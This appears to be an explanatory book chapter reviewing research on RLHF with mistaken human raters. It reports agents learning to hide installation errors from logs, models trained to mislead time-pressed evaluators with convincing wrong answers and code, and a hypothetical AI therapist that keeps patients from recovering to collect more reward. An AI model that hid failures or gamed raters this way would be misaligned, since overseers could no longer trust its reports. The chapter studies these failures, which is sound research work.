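In the paper's main example, an agent has to install the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. The driver always installs correctly, but CUDA may fail. The agent can stop after installing the driver or try to install CUDA. If it tries, it can also discard any error message by adding a few characters to the command. The log then still shows a success but contains no trace of a failure. The rewards below include a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure.

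| What happened | What the log shows | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 |
| The agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 |

The log is the same whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. If the rater sees this log and thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, she scores it 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. An agent that fails and hides the error therefore gets −2, while one that fails openly gets −4. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three policies compare as follows.

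| Policy | Real expected reward | Expected score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on her scores produces an agent that hides errors, although she would be better off with one that shows them. Hiding errors looks better to her than showing them when her suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding a failure. This threshold is 83% when r is 1 and 50% when r is 5. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of simulated raters, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly at this threshold.

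In this calculation, the rater's suspicion stays at 50% even after the agent has learned to hide every failure. If she knew the agent's policy, she would know that a log without CUDA always meant a hidden failure, and would score it −5. Hiding errors would then look worth 3, its real value. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, a rater who knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly would value policies correctly. They consider such a rater unrealistic, and a real one also has to judge an agent whose policy keeps changing during training.

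### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They define it relative to a reference policy, here the one that is actually best for the rater. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, on average, she overestimates its reward by more than she overestimates the reference policy's, and it also gets a higher expected score. In the example, she overestimates the error-hiding policy by 1.5 and does not overestimate the open one. The definition doesn't mention intentions, and an agent can learn to hide errors by trial and error without representing what the rater believes.

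A more suspicious rater prevents the agent from hiding errors but can lead it to attempt installations it should skip. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. Stopping is worth 1 to the rater, but she scores it −4.4 because she is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown is worth −2.5 on average, and she scores it correctly. Trying with errors hidden gets −2.9 on average. Training therefore produces an agent that tries to install CUDA and shows any errors, because visible errors prove to the rater that it isn't hiding them.

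This is overjustification, in which the rater underestimates the agent's reward by less than under the best policy, but the agent also delivers less reward than that policy would. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets her supervisor for an hour a week and spends the whole hour describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

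When the chance of success is below one third, stopping is the best policy, but standard RLHF won't learn it, however suspicious the rater is. A failed attempt with hidden errors produces the same log as stopping, and a successful attempt produces a much better one, so trying and hiding any errors always looks better to the rater than stopping.

In a second example, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work that installs without a message when it succeeds. The rater's reward is 1 for Python alone, 6 for Python with NumPy, and 0 if the NumPy installation fails. The agent can also produce a long log showing that NumPy is installed, but reading it lowers her reward by 1. If NumPy installs half the time, the best policy is to try installing it without the long log, for an expected reward of 3.

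Suppose the log doesn't mention NumPy. A trusting rater, who thinks it is 90% likely that the agent installed NumPy silently, scores the log 5.5. The agent then learns to stop after installing Python and take credit for NumPy, which earns a real reward 2 below that of the best policy. A distrustful rater, who thinks a silent installation is only 10% likely, scores the log 1.5. The agent then learns to install NumPy with the long log, which earns a real reward of 2.5, or 0.5 below the best policy.

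Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways to go wrong when the events fully determine what the rater sees. If training on her scores produces a policy that is not the best by real reward, and the best policy does not get the top score, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The learned policy has a higher score than the best one but a lower real reward, so its score minus its real reward must be larger. She must therefore overestimate the learned policy by more, or underestimate it by less, than the best one. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and it assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

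### An experiment with people short of time

A rater can also have all the evidence but lack the time to examine it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for raters with little time to catch. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

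For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and had evaluators judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests.

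| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

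The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's code was harder to read, so they had to rely on those tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and failed the evaluator's first one. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

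Wen and colleagues also recorded evaluators' confidence, but they warn against treating the answers as probabilities because the payments were not a proper scoring rule. An evaluator who thought she had a 50% chance of being right about a program would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75% confidence.

The training had a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by sounding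 more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then trained a newer model with the full passage, step-by-step reasoning and the Chatbot Arena type of reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, did not fall as the reward rose. Something else about the original set-up, perhaps the older model, must therefore have contributed to that fall.

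Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

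The human judgements remain good evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the agent sees everything and could do the task well, whereas Wen and colleagues' question-answering model saw almost as little as its reward model did. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

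### If the learner knows what the rater believes

A learner that knew the rater's beliefs could fit the reward to what she thought had happened. Take the distrustful rater in the NumPy example, who gives a score of 1.5 to a log that doesn't mention NumPy. From her choices between other logs, the learner can work out that stopping after Python is worth 1 to her. If it also knows that she puts the chance of a silent installation at 10%, it can solve

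0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (value of a silent installation) = 1.5

and get the correct value of 6. (The overall level of the rewards stays unknown, but this does not affect which policy is best.)

The same approach fails for CUDA. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent set errors to be hidden. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values each at 11, so she scores the log 11. She would give it the same score if success were worth 21 with errors set to be hidden and 1 with errors set to be shown. No comparison of logs can distinguish these two reward functions. But an agent trained on the second would hide errors, because with a 50% chance of success, hiding them would be worth 8 and showing them −1.5.

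Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the ambiguity. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if, apart from a constant, the difference between them averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log she could see. The same route was best under all of the commuter's alternative reward functions until the roadworks started, but the two reward functions in the CUDA example have different best policies from the start.

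In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that takes the rater's beliefs into account. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the other version found it in three cases. In the fourth, the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, the agent still hid its errors. In one of the three successes, the ambiguity could also have led to a bad policy, and the researchers attributed the good result to luck.

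In practice, nobody will know a rater's beliefs exactly. When there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred rewards, but the constant of proportionality can be large. If the learner uses 20% for the distrustful rater's probability instead of 10%, it will infer that a silent NumPy installation is worth 3.5 to her. If it uses 5%, it will infer 11. If it uses anything above 50%, it will infer a value below 2, which is too low to justify the risk of a failed installation.

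Without information about the rater's beliefs, a learner can't determine the value. A score of 1.5 fits a value of 2 with a belief of 50%, or a value of 51 with a belief of 1%, just as Alice's fold fitted opposite rewards with opposite beliefs. The learner may also lack information about what the rater saw, for instance whether she scrolled far enough to reach an error message. It then has to infer the reward from choices averaged over everything she might have seen, which is possible only under further conditions.

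Developers could reduce the problem by paying for some thorough reviews alongside the quick ones. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the rater ask the agent what happened, but no one has a reliable way to get an AI to reveal everything relevant it knows.

### Beliefs about features

No rater has a probability for every possible sequence of a thousand commands, and nobody could write them all down for her. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler description. They assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole, and that each feature is present to some degree. Her rating is then

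rating = sum over features of (how strongly she thinks the feature is present) × (how much she likes it)

The real value of the behaviour has the same form, with the true strengths in place of the believed ones.

A learner that knows what a rater believes can assign her feedback to the behaviour she thought she was rating. In an early RLHF experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They gave positive feedback, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. A learner that knew what these raters believed would have concluded that they liked grasping.

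One of the paper's examples shows how few ratings this can require. The aim is to write stories that a particular child will enjoy, and four features matter.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second rating from the fourth gives a value of 2 for a non-linear plot. The values must then be −1 for moral lessons, −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. A learner that can measure these features in any story can now predict how much the child will like it.

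The calculation uses the strengths that the rater perceives, so it can work even if she is sometimes wrong. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. She gives a working program 2 because she doesn't notice its security hole. If she never notices holes, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds them, and a reward function that favours security holes fits just as well as the true one. But if she notices the hole in another working program and gives it −3, a learner that knows what she noticed in each case gets the correct value of −5. If the learner instead assumed that she noticed both holes, and already knew the value of working code, it would average the hole's apparent values of 0 and −5 and get −2.5.

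Lang and Forré prove that the reward can be recovered if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater believed she saw in various observations. The rater can misread many observations, but she must sometimes notice each kind of flaw that matters, in combinations that let the learner separate the flaws' effects.

### Approximating the rater's beliefs

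This still requires the learner to know which features the rater uses and what she believes about them. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a broader belief model could replace the true one. A broader model covers the true one if every set of rewards in the true model has a counterpart in the broader model that gives every behaviour the same real value and every observation the same rating. If the broader model also leaves no ambiguity, any rewards in it that fit the ratings give every behaviour its correct value.

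A model can be too broad, because extra features may add ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the rater views from below. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. A model that gives every arrangement its own reward can add 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 for pressing in its mirror image. The two look the same from below, so the changes cancel in her ratings. A model that requires mirror images to have equal rewards still covers her true beliefs, and here it leaves no ambiguity.

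For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the broader model from the internal activations of a capable AI model, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One version of the AI model would process the full record of an agent's behaviour, and its activations would represent the true features. A second version would process only what the rater saw and would ideally miss whatever she missed. Developers would find weights that turn the second version's activations into her ratings, then apply the same weights to the first version's activations to calculate the reward. They wouldn't need to know which activations correspond to a security hole. But each of the rater's concepts would have to match a weighted sum of activations that works in both versions. Research on sparse autoencoders, which extract interpretable features from a model's activations, suggests that such sums often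 exist.

The second version is the most speculative part. If the rater only lacks information, developers could use the same AI model and show it only what she saw. If she also lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable copy from earlier in its training. They did not test either idea. A prompt may change what the model writes without changing what its activations represent, since other researchers have sometimes been able to read whether a statement is true from a model's activations while the model was writing something false. An earlier copy might miss different things than a person would. And if the ratings come from comparisons, the unknown overall level of the scores may start to cause problems, because the total size of the activations varies between inputs.

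Wen and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to be cautious about relying on activations. They tested a detector that reads a model's activations to identify bad programs. It was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. Perhaps the RLHF model did not represent its programs as wrong. If so, its activations could not have supplied the true features that Lang and Forré's method needs.

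## Raters who guess what an AI will do next

Even a rater who sees everything in a clip may have to guess what happens next, because the clip usually ends before the task does. A chess player comparing two short sequences of moves, neither of which contains a win, will probably prefer the one that leaves her side in a better position. Her choice depends on how she expects the game to continue, and she may be wrong.

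### Two raters who want the same treasure

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate the problem with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot is in cell 2 of a row of seven. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and reaching the treasure in cell 7 adds 10 and ends the task. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to the end of the row. In clip B it takes two steps right.

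One rater knows that the row ends in a wall, so she prefers B. Another thinks the row wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She prefers A because she thinks it leaves the robot one step from the treasure.

Human models for such choices all use the exponential formula, but they differ in the score they give a clip:

- Reward so far is the total reward within the clip. Standard RLHF uses this score.
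- Cumulative advantage measures how good the decisions in the clip were. For each action, it takes the total reward the rater expects after that action and subtracts what she would expect after the best available one. A clip without mistakes scores 0.
- Bootstrapped return is the reward so far plus the rater's estimate of the reward still to come from the place where the clip ends.

| Score | Rater who knows about the wall | Rater who thinks the row wraps round |
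|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | A: −1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | A: −2, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | A: 3, B: 5 | A: 8, B: 5 |

Reward so far wrongly predicts that both raters will prefer A, because A is shorter. Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the right preferences. With noise of 1, the rater who knows about the wall chooses B 88% of the time, and the other rater chooses A 95% of the time.

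Suppose a learner infers the reward from the choices of the rater who thinks the row wraps round. If it assumes that she scores clips by reward so far, it can explain her preference for A only by something inside the clip, so it infers that she likes the left end of the row.

A learner that uses cumulative advantage makes a similar mistake if its model includes the wall and it assumes that she knows about the wall too. Her choices imply that the best action in cell 1 is to keep going left, but the wall stops the robot from moving. The learner can only explain her choices by inferring a reward for pushing against the wall, so the robot will then do that.

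With bootstrapped return, a learner estimates the rewards and her expectations separately. It can attribute her preference for A to a high expectation at the left end, ignore that expectation, and use the rewards to plan a route in the real row. It can separate the two because her expectation counts only where a clip ends, while rewards count at every step. For example, suppose one clip shows the robot going from cell 2 to 1, 2 and 3, and another shows it going from cell 2 to 3, 2 and 3. Both take three steps and end in the same cell, so her expectations cancel. She has no preference between them, although she would choose the first if she liked the left end for its own sake.

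### When the method works

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a learner can recover the reward in this way under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the rater's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she compares clips by imagining how they would continue. She must imagine every continuation using the same policy and the same beliefs about the environment, and prefer clip A to clip B exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines after A to the one she imagines after B. Her beliefs can be wrong, but they must imply that the effect of any clip eventually fades, so that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the clip ended.

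Under these assumptions, some combination of rewards and expectations reproduces all her choices between clips. In every such combination, the rewards rank complete futures as she does. Her beliefs affect these rewards only through the average reward per step that she expects in the long run, and subtracting the same average from every reward doesn't change which future is better.

The requirement that effects fade excludes some ordinary beliefs, such as a rater's belief that one clip leaves a car about to be wrecked for good and another leaves it about to arrive safely. The theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result because it assumes a model of how rewards and beliefs produce choices. The learner also gets a person's reactions to outcomes, unlike an observer who sees only her actions.

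In a simulation, two artificial raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them thought the grid wrapped around at the edges. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported, a person would need between 12 and 21 hours.

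The number is large partly because the researchers made the task harder by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. Learning was faster with such pairs, especially when differences in the raters' expectations were large compared with the rewards. So a developer who can choose the clips can reduce the influence of raters' beliefs without finding out what they are.

The method still depends on raters choosing by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when raters choose differently. The table shows whether a learner that itself knows how the environment works is guaranteed, with unlimited data, to learn a reward function that agrees with what the raters want.

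| How raters choose | Learner assumes reward so far | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, which is a good reason to use it, but it fails when raters judge decisions by a mistaken idea of the environment. Suppose a clip shows the robot bumping into the left wall. A rater who scores by bootstrapped return sees that the robot is still in cell 1 and has wasted a step, while one who scores by cumulative advantage gives the robot full marks for trying to go through the wall.

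A real rater who saw that clip would probably stop believing that the row wraps round, but the model keeps her beliefs fixed. Van Roy (2025) adds in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that the rater may not divide the world into the same states as the learner. The learner would then have to find out which distinctions matter to her and how much she values them.

### Treating means as ends

A learner that ignores raters' expectations can go badly wrong even when those expectations are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

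Their main example has three states, which we can call waiting, preparing and getting paid. Suppose a waiting agent has a 1% chance at each step of being able to start preparing for a job. Preparing costs 1 per step. The agent can keep preparing as long as it likes or move on and get paid 100, after which it has to wait again. If it moves on immediately, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If it prepares forever, it loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

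Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to preparing, because raters liked seeing the agent get that far. Preparing forever then scores 5 per step, while finishing jobs averages only about 1.03, so the agent never finishes one. Any learned reward above 0.99 for preparing has the same effect, even though getting paid is worth 100.

Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward that mixes means and ends by combining the true reward of each state with its value, meaning the reward expected from there on. They prove that, however small the fixed share given to value, an agent that maximises the combination will do as badly as possible if the true reward available is large enough and the chance to earn it is rare enough.

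Standard RLHF can learn the value function in place of the reward. Suppose raters compare single steps from the same state and choose by bootstrapped return, with correct expectations, while the learning algorithm treats their choices as based on reward so far. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. In the job example, it would assign about 0 to waiting, 97 to preparing and 99 to getting paid. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

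The bonuses in Rawat and Rust's alternative reward functions cancel out, but here the agent collects the bonus for preparing at every step.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a stage on the way to it is easy to repeat. They describe an agent trained with a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stopped at the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A therapist trained on comparisons of professional sessions might have its patients resist for a minute again and again, because a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more reward.

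### What the rater thinks the agent can do

A rater who imagines what happens after a clip also has to imagine how well the agent will behave. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car arrives and −100 if it goes over the edge, and the long road is worth 6. The short road is better only if the chance of a fall is below 3.6%. A rater who thinks the trained car will fall 1% of the time values the short road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the car will actually fall 10% of the time, the short road is worth −1 and the long road is better.

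Dandekar and colleagues argue that a rater should have accurate beliefs about the best agent that training on her answers could produce, rather than imagine a perfect driver, as cumulative advantage normally assumes she does. That agent would be a perfect driver if the comparisons were unlimited and error-free and the agent were capable of any policy, but otherwise it might be much worse.

They also limit the damage from a mistaken belief. If the rater is wrong by δ about the value of one action in one state, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most

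δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. An error of 1 can therefore cost up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and up to 100 when it is 0.99. The proof assumes that she compares single steps without slips, and that the agent learns each state separately and follows all her preferences.

Dandekar and colleagues apply the same formula to errors about several actions, using the largest error. This seems too optimistic. For example, a state might recur at every step, with γ of 0.9, and offer one action worth 10 and another worth 8.5. A rater who is wrong by 1 about each, in opposite directions, may value them at 9 and 9.5. Training then produces an agent that always takes the worse action and gets a total 15 below the best, although the formula allows a loss of at most 10.

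In a simulated grid with cliffs, the agent sometimes moved at random, and artificial raters had correct or incorrect beliefs about how often it did. These were the average total rewards after training.

| Random moves the rater expects | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
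| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the 10% column, where raters who expected no random moves did better. The correct belief helped only slightly when the agent was clumsy. The largest losses in this grid came from underestimating a perfect agent.

To see whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

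People who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crashes has the stronger preference for caution is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed clearly from the control group. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so it may not describe the less certain choices that make up much of ordinary rating. The crash video may also have reminded people how bad accidents are, which would change what they wanted from any car as well as what they believed about this one.

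### Comparisons, corrections and stopping the agent

Beliefs about the environment affect other kinds of feedback too. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, report an experiment in which 211 people helped an elf plan a route to a cookie past a number of holes. Everyone had the same goal, but half read that the ground was stable and half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from her falls.

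Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made her plan again from there. The obstacles stood in for an off switch. For each kind of feedback, the researchers measured how closely people's routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

Before giving feedback, people rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. Those who had read that the ground was stable gave lower ratings, and people who gave lower ratings tended to give less cautious feedback. The estimated effect through these beliefs was 0.59 standard deviations for people whose map showed grass and 0.33 for those whose map showed ice. The average over both maps was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65). Shaheen and colleagues found no clear difference between the three kinds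 of feedback.

The instructions also had an effect of 0.48 standard deviations with the grass map and 0.66 with the ice map that the measured beliefs did not explain. This may be because a single rating on a five-point scale misses much of what people believe, or because some participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs, so the experiment is stronger evidence that descriptions of the ground change feedback than it is of how much of that change comes from beliefs.

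Developers probably can't avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections or an off switch. If someone stops a robot because she wrongly thinks it is about to slip, she will seem to dislike the route, and she won't find out that the route was safe.

### Changing the rater instead of the model

Developers could also keep a simple model of how people behave and get raters to behave more like it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways to do this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used a game in which a van gained or lost points for moving, collecting coins, hitting a sheep or reaching its destination. All participants learned the point values, then compared short routes.

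Some participants saw each route's score under the target rule, which was either reward so far or cumulative advantage. Others learned to calculate the score themselves and practised with feedback. For a third group, only the question changed. It asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making, instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The table shows how often people's choices matched the target rule.

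| Intervention | Target rule | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the scores | Reward so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the scores | Cumulative advantage | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Reward so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Cumulative advantage | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Reward so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Cumulative advantage | 72.9% | 72.6% |
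| Changing the question | Reward so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Cumulative advantage | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the scores worked well, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training is practical and had a large effect, though people trained in cumulative advantage followed it no better than untrained people in a new game. They also reported more difficulty concentrating than people trained in reward so far. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but it had a clear effect only for reward so far. Each group in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people.

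Choices that match the rule better don't always produce a better reward function. When people were trained to choose clips by the reward so far, the learned rewards often led to poor driving, because too few of the clips ended early. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the choice between them, so the learning algorithm can't determine whether it is good or bad to keep driving. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with clips that reached the destination early improved the results. In most of the other experiments, the interventions led to good driving more often.

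Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how people express their rewards, not the rewards themselves. This is plausible when the experimenters have assigned the point values, but nobody has such a list for a real rater. If she cares about something that the rule leaves out, training may teach her to stop reporting it, which would make her answers look more consistent. Participants trained in reward so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for cumulative advantage.

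Untrained raters are not a neutral standard either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their judgements when they knew they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it a norm. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current agent behaves, but only if the examples are representative. A company could otherwise get the ratings it wanted by hiding the agent's failures.

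Teaching a rater a scoring rule does not correct her beliefs about the world. If she is trained in cumulative advantage but thinks the row wraps round, she can apply the rule correctly and her answers can still lead the robot to the wall. Training her to judge clips by reward so far would keep that belief out of her answers, but she would then choose clip A over clip B just because it is shorter, and the learner could no longer use clips that never reach the treasure to infer that she wants it.

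## AI assistants whose users are mistaken or cannot say what they want

Raters shape an AI system before its release, and afterwards its users tell it what they want, often in a sentence or two. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with an extremely long layover because she didn't think to rule that out. Ellis and Huang (2026) use this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to introduce an experiment on whether an assistant learns more from people's choices or from their instructions.

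### Choices and instructions

The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They could see those choices while they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They then made 13 new choices. For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the instructions, and had both predict the new choices. Participants' bonuses could depend on either agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

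| What the AI model received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her choices on easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from her choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

Random guessing would get 50%. The AI model reached 65% without knowing anything about the person, presumably because almost everyone prefers some of these lotteries to others. Over that baseline, her instructions added about 6 points and her 13 choices about 9. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the gain from the instructions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, got 75%, so the AI model seems to have used the choices well.

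Words can carry nearly as much information as choices, since the instructions that Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for those that people wrote, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often. People apparently had trouble putting their preferences into words. But an AI model doesn't always do better. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions got only 71%.

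Agents were more accurate with choices for 46% of participants and with instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest for people who departed from the standard theory of choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. The theory implies that she should still choose the $30 if both probabilities are divided by four, giving her a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, but many people switch to the $40. The first 13 questions gave each participant four chances to be inconsistent in this way. Each inconsistency was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given the participant's instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given her choices.

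Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not clearly different from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. But each person had only 13 new questions, so luck must have decided many of the close cases, and nobody could have predicted those.

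An assistant will often have both a user's choices and their instructions, and the two may conflict. The Claude agent given only the choices and the one given only the instructions disagreed on 25% of questions. Each question had two options, so one agent was right whenever they disagreed, and the overall scores imply that the instructions-only agent was right in only about 44% of these cases. But when Claude received both the choices and the instructions, it agreed with the instructions-only agent in 67% of them. GPT-5.4 did the same in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed.

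Every lottery stated its probabilities, so participants had little room to disagree about the odds, and their choices mostly reflected how they felt about risk. Few real decisions come with stated odds. A traveller who keeps booking 50-minute connections may be willing to gamble for a shorter journey, or she may think that hardly anyone misses a connection at that airport. An assistant can predict from her bookings that she will do it again, but not whether she would want to if she knew that a third of passengers miss the second flight. An assistant that repeated her mistake would count as a success in the experiment, which measured agreement with what people chose. When a user's beliefs are wrong, an instruction such as "I really must not miss a connection" could be more useful than any number of past bookings.

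### Requests that rest on a mistake

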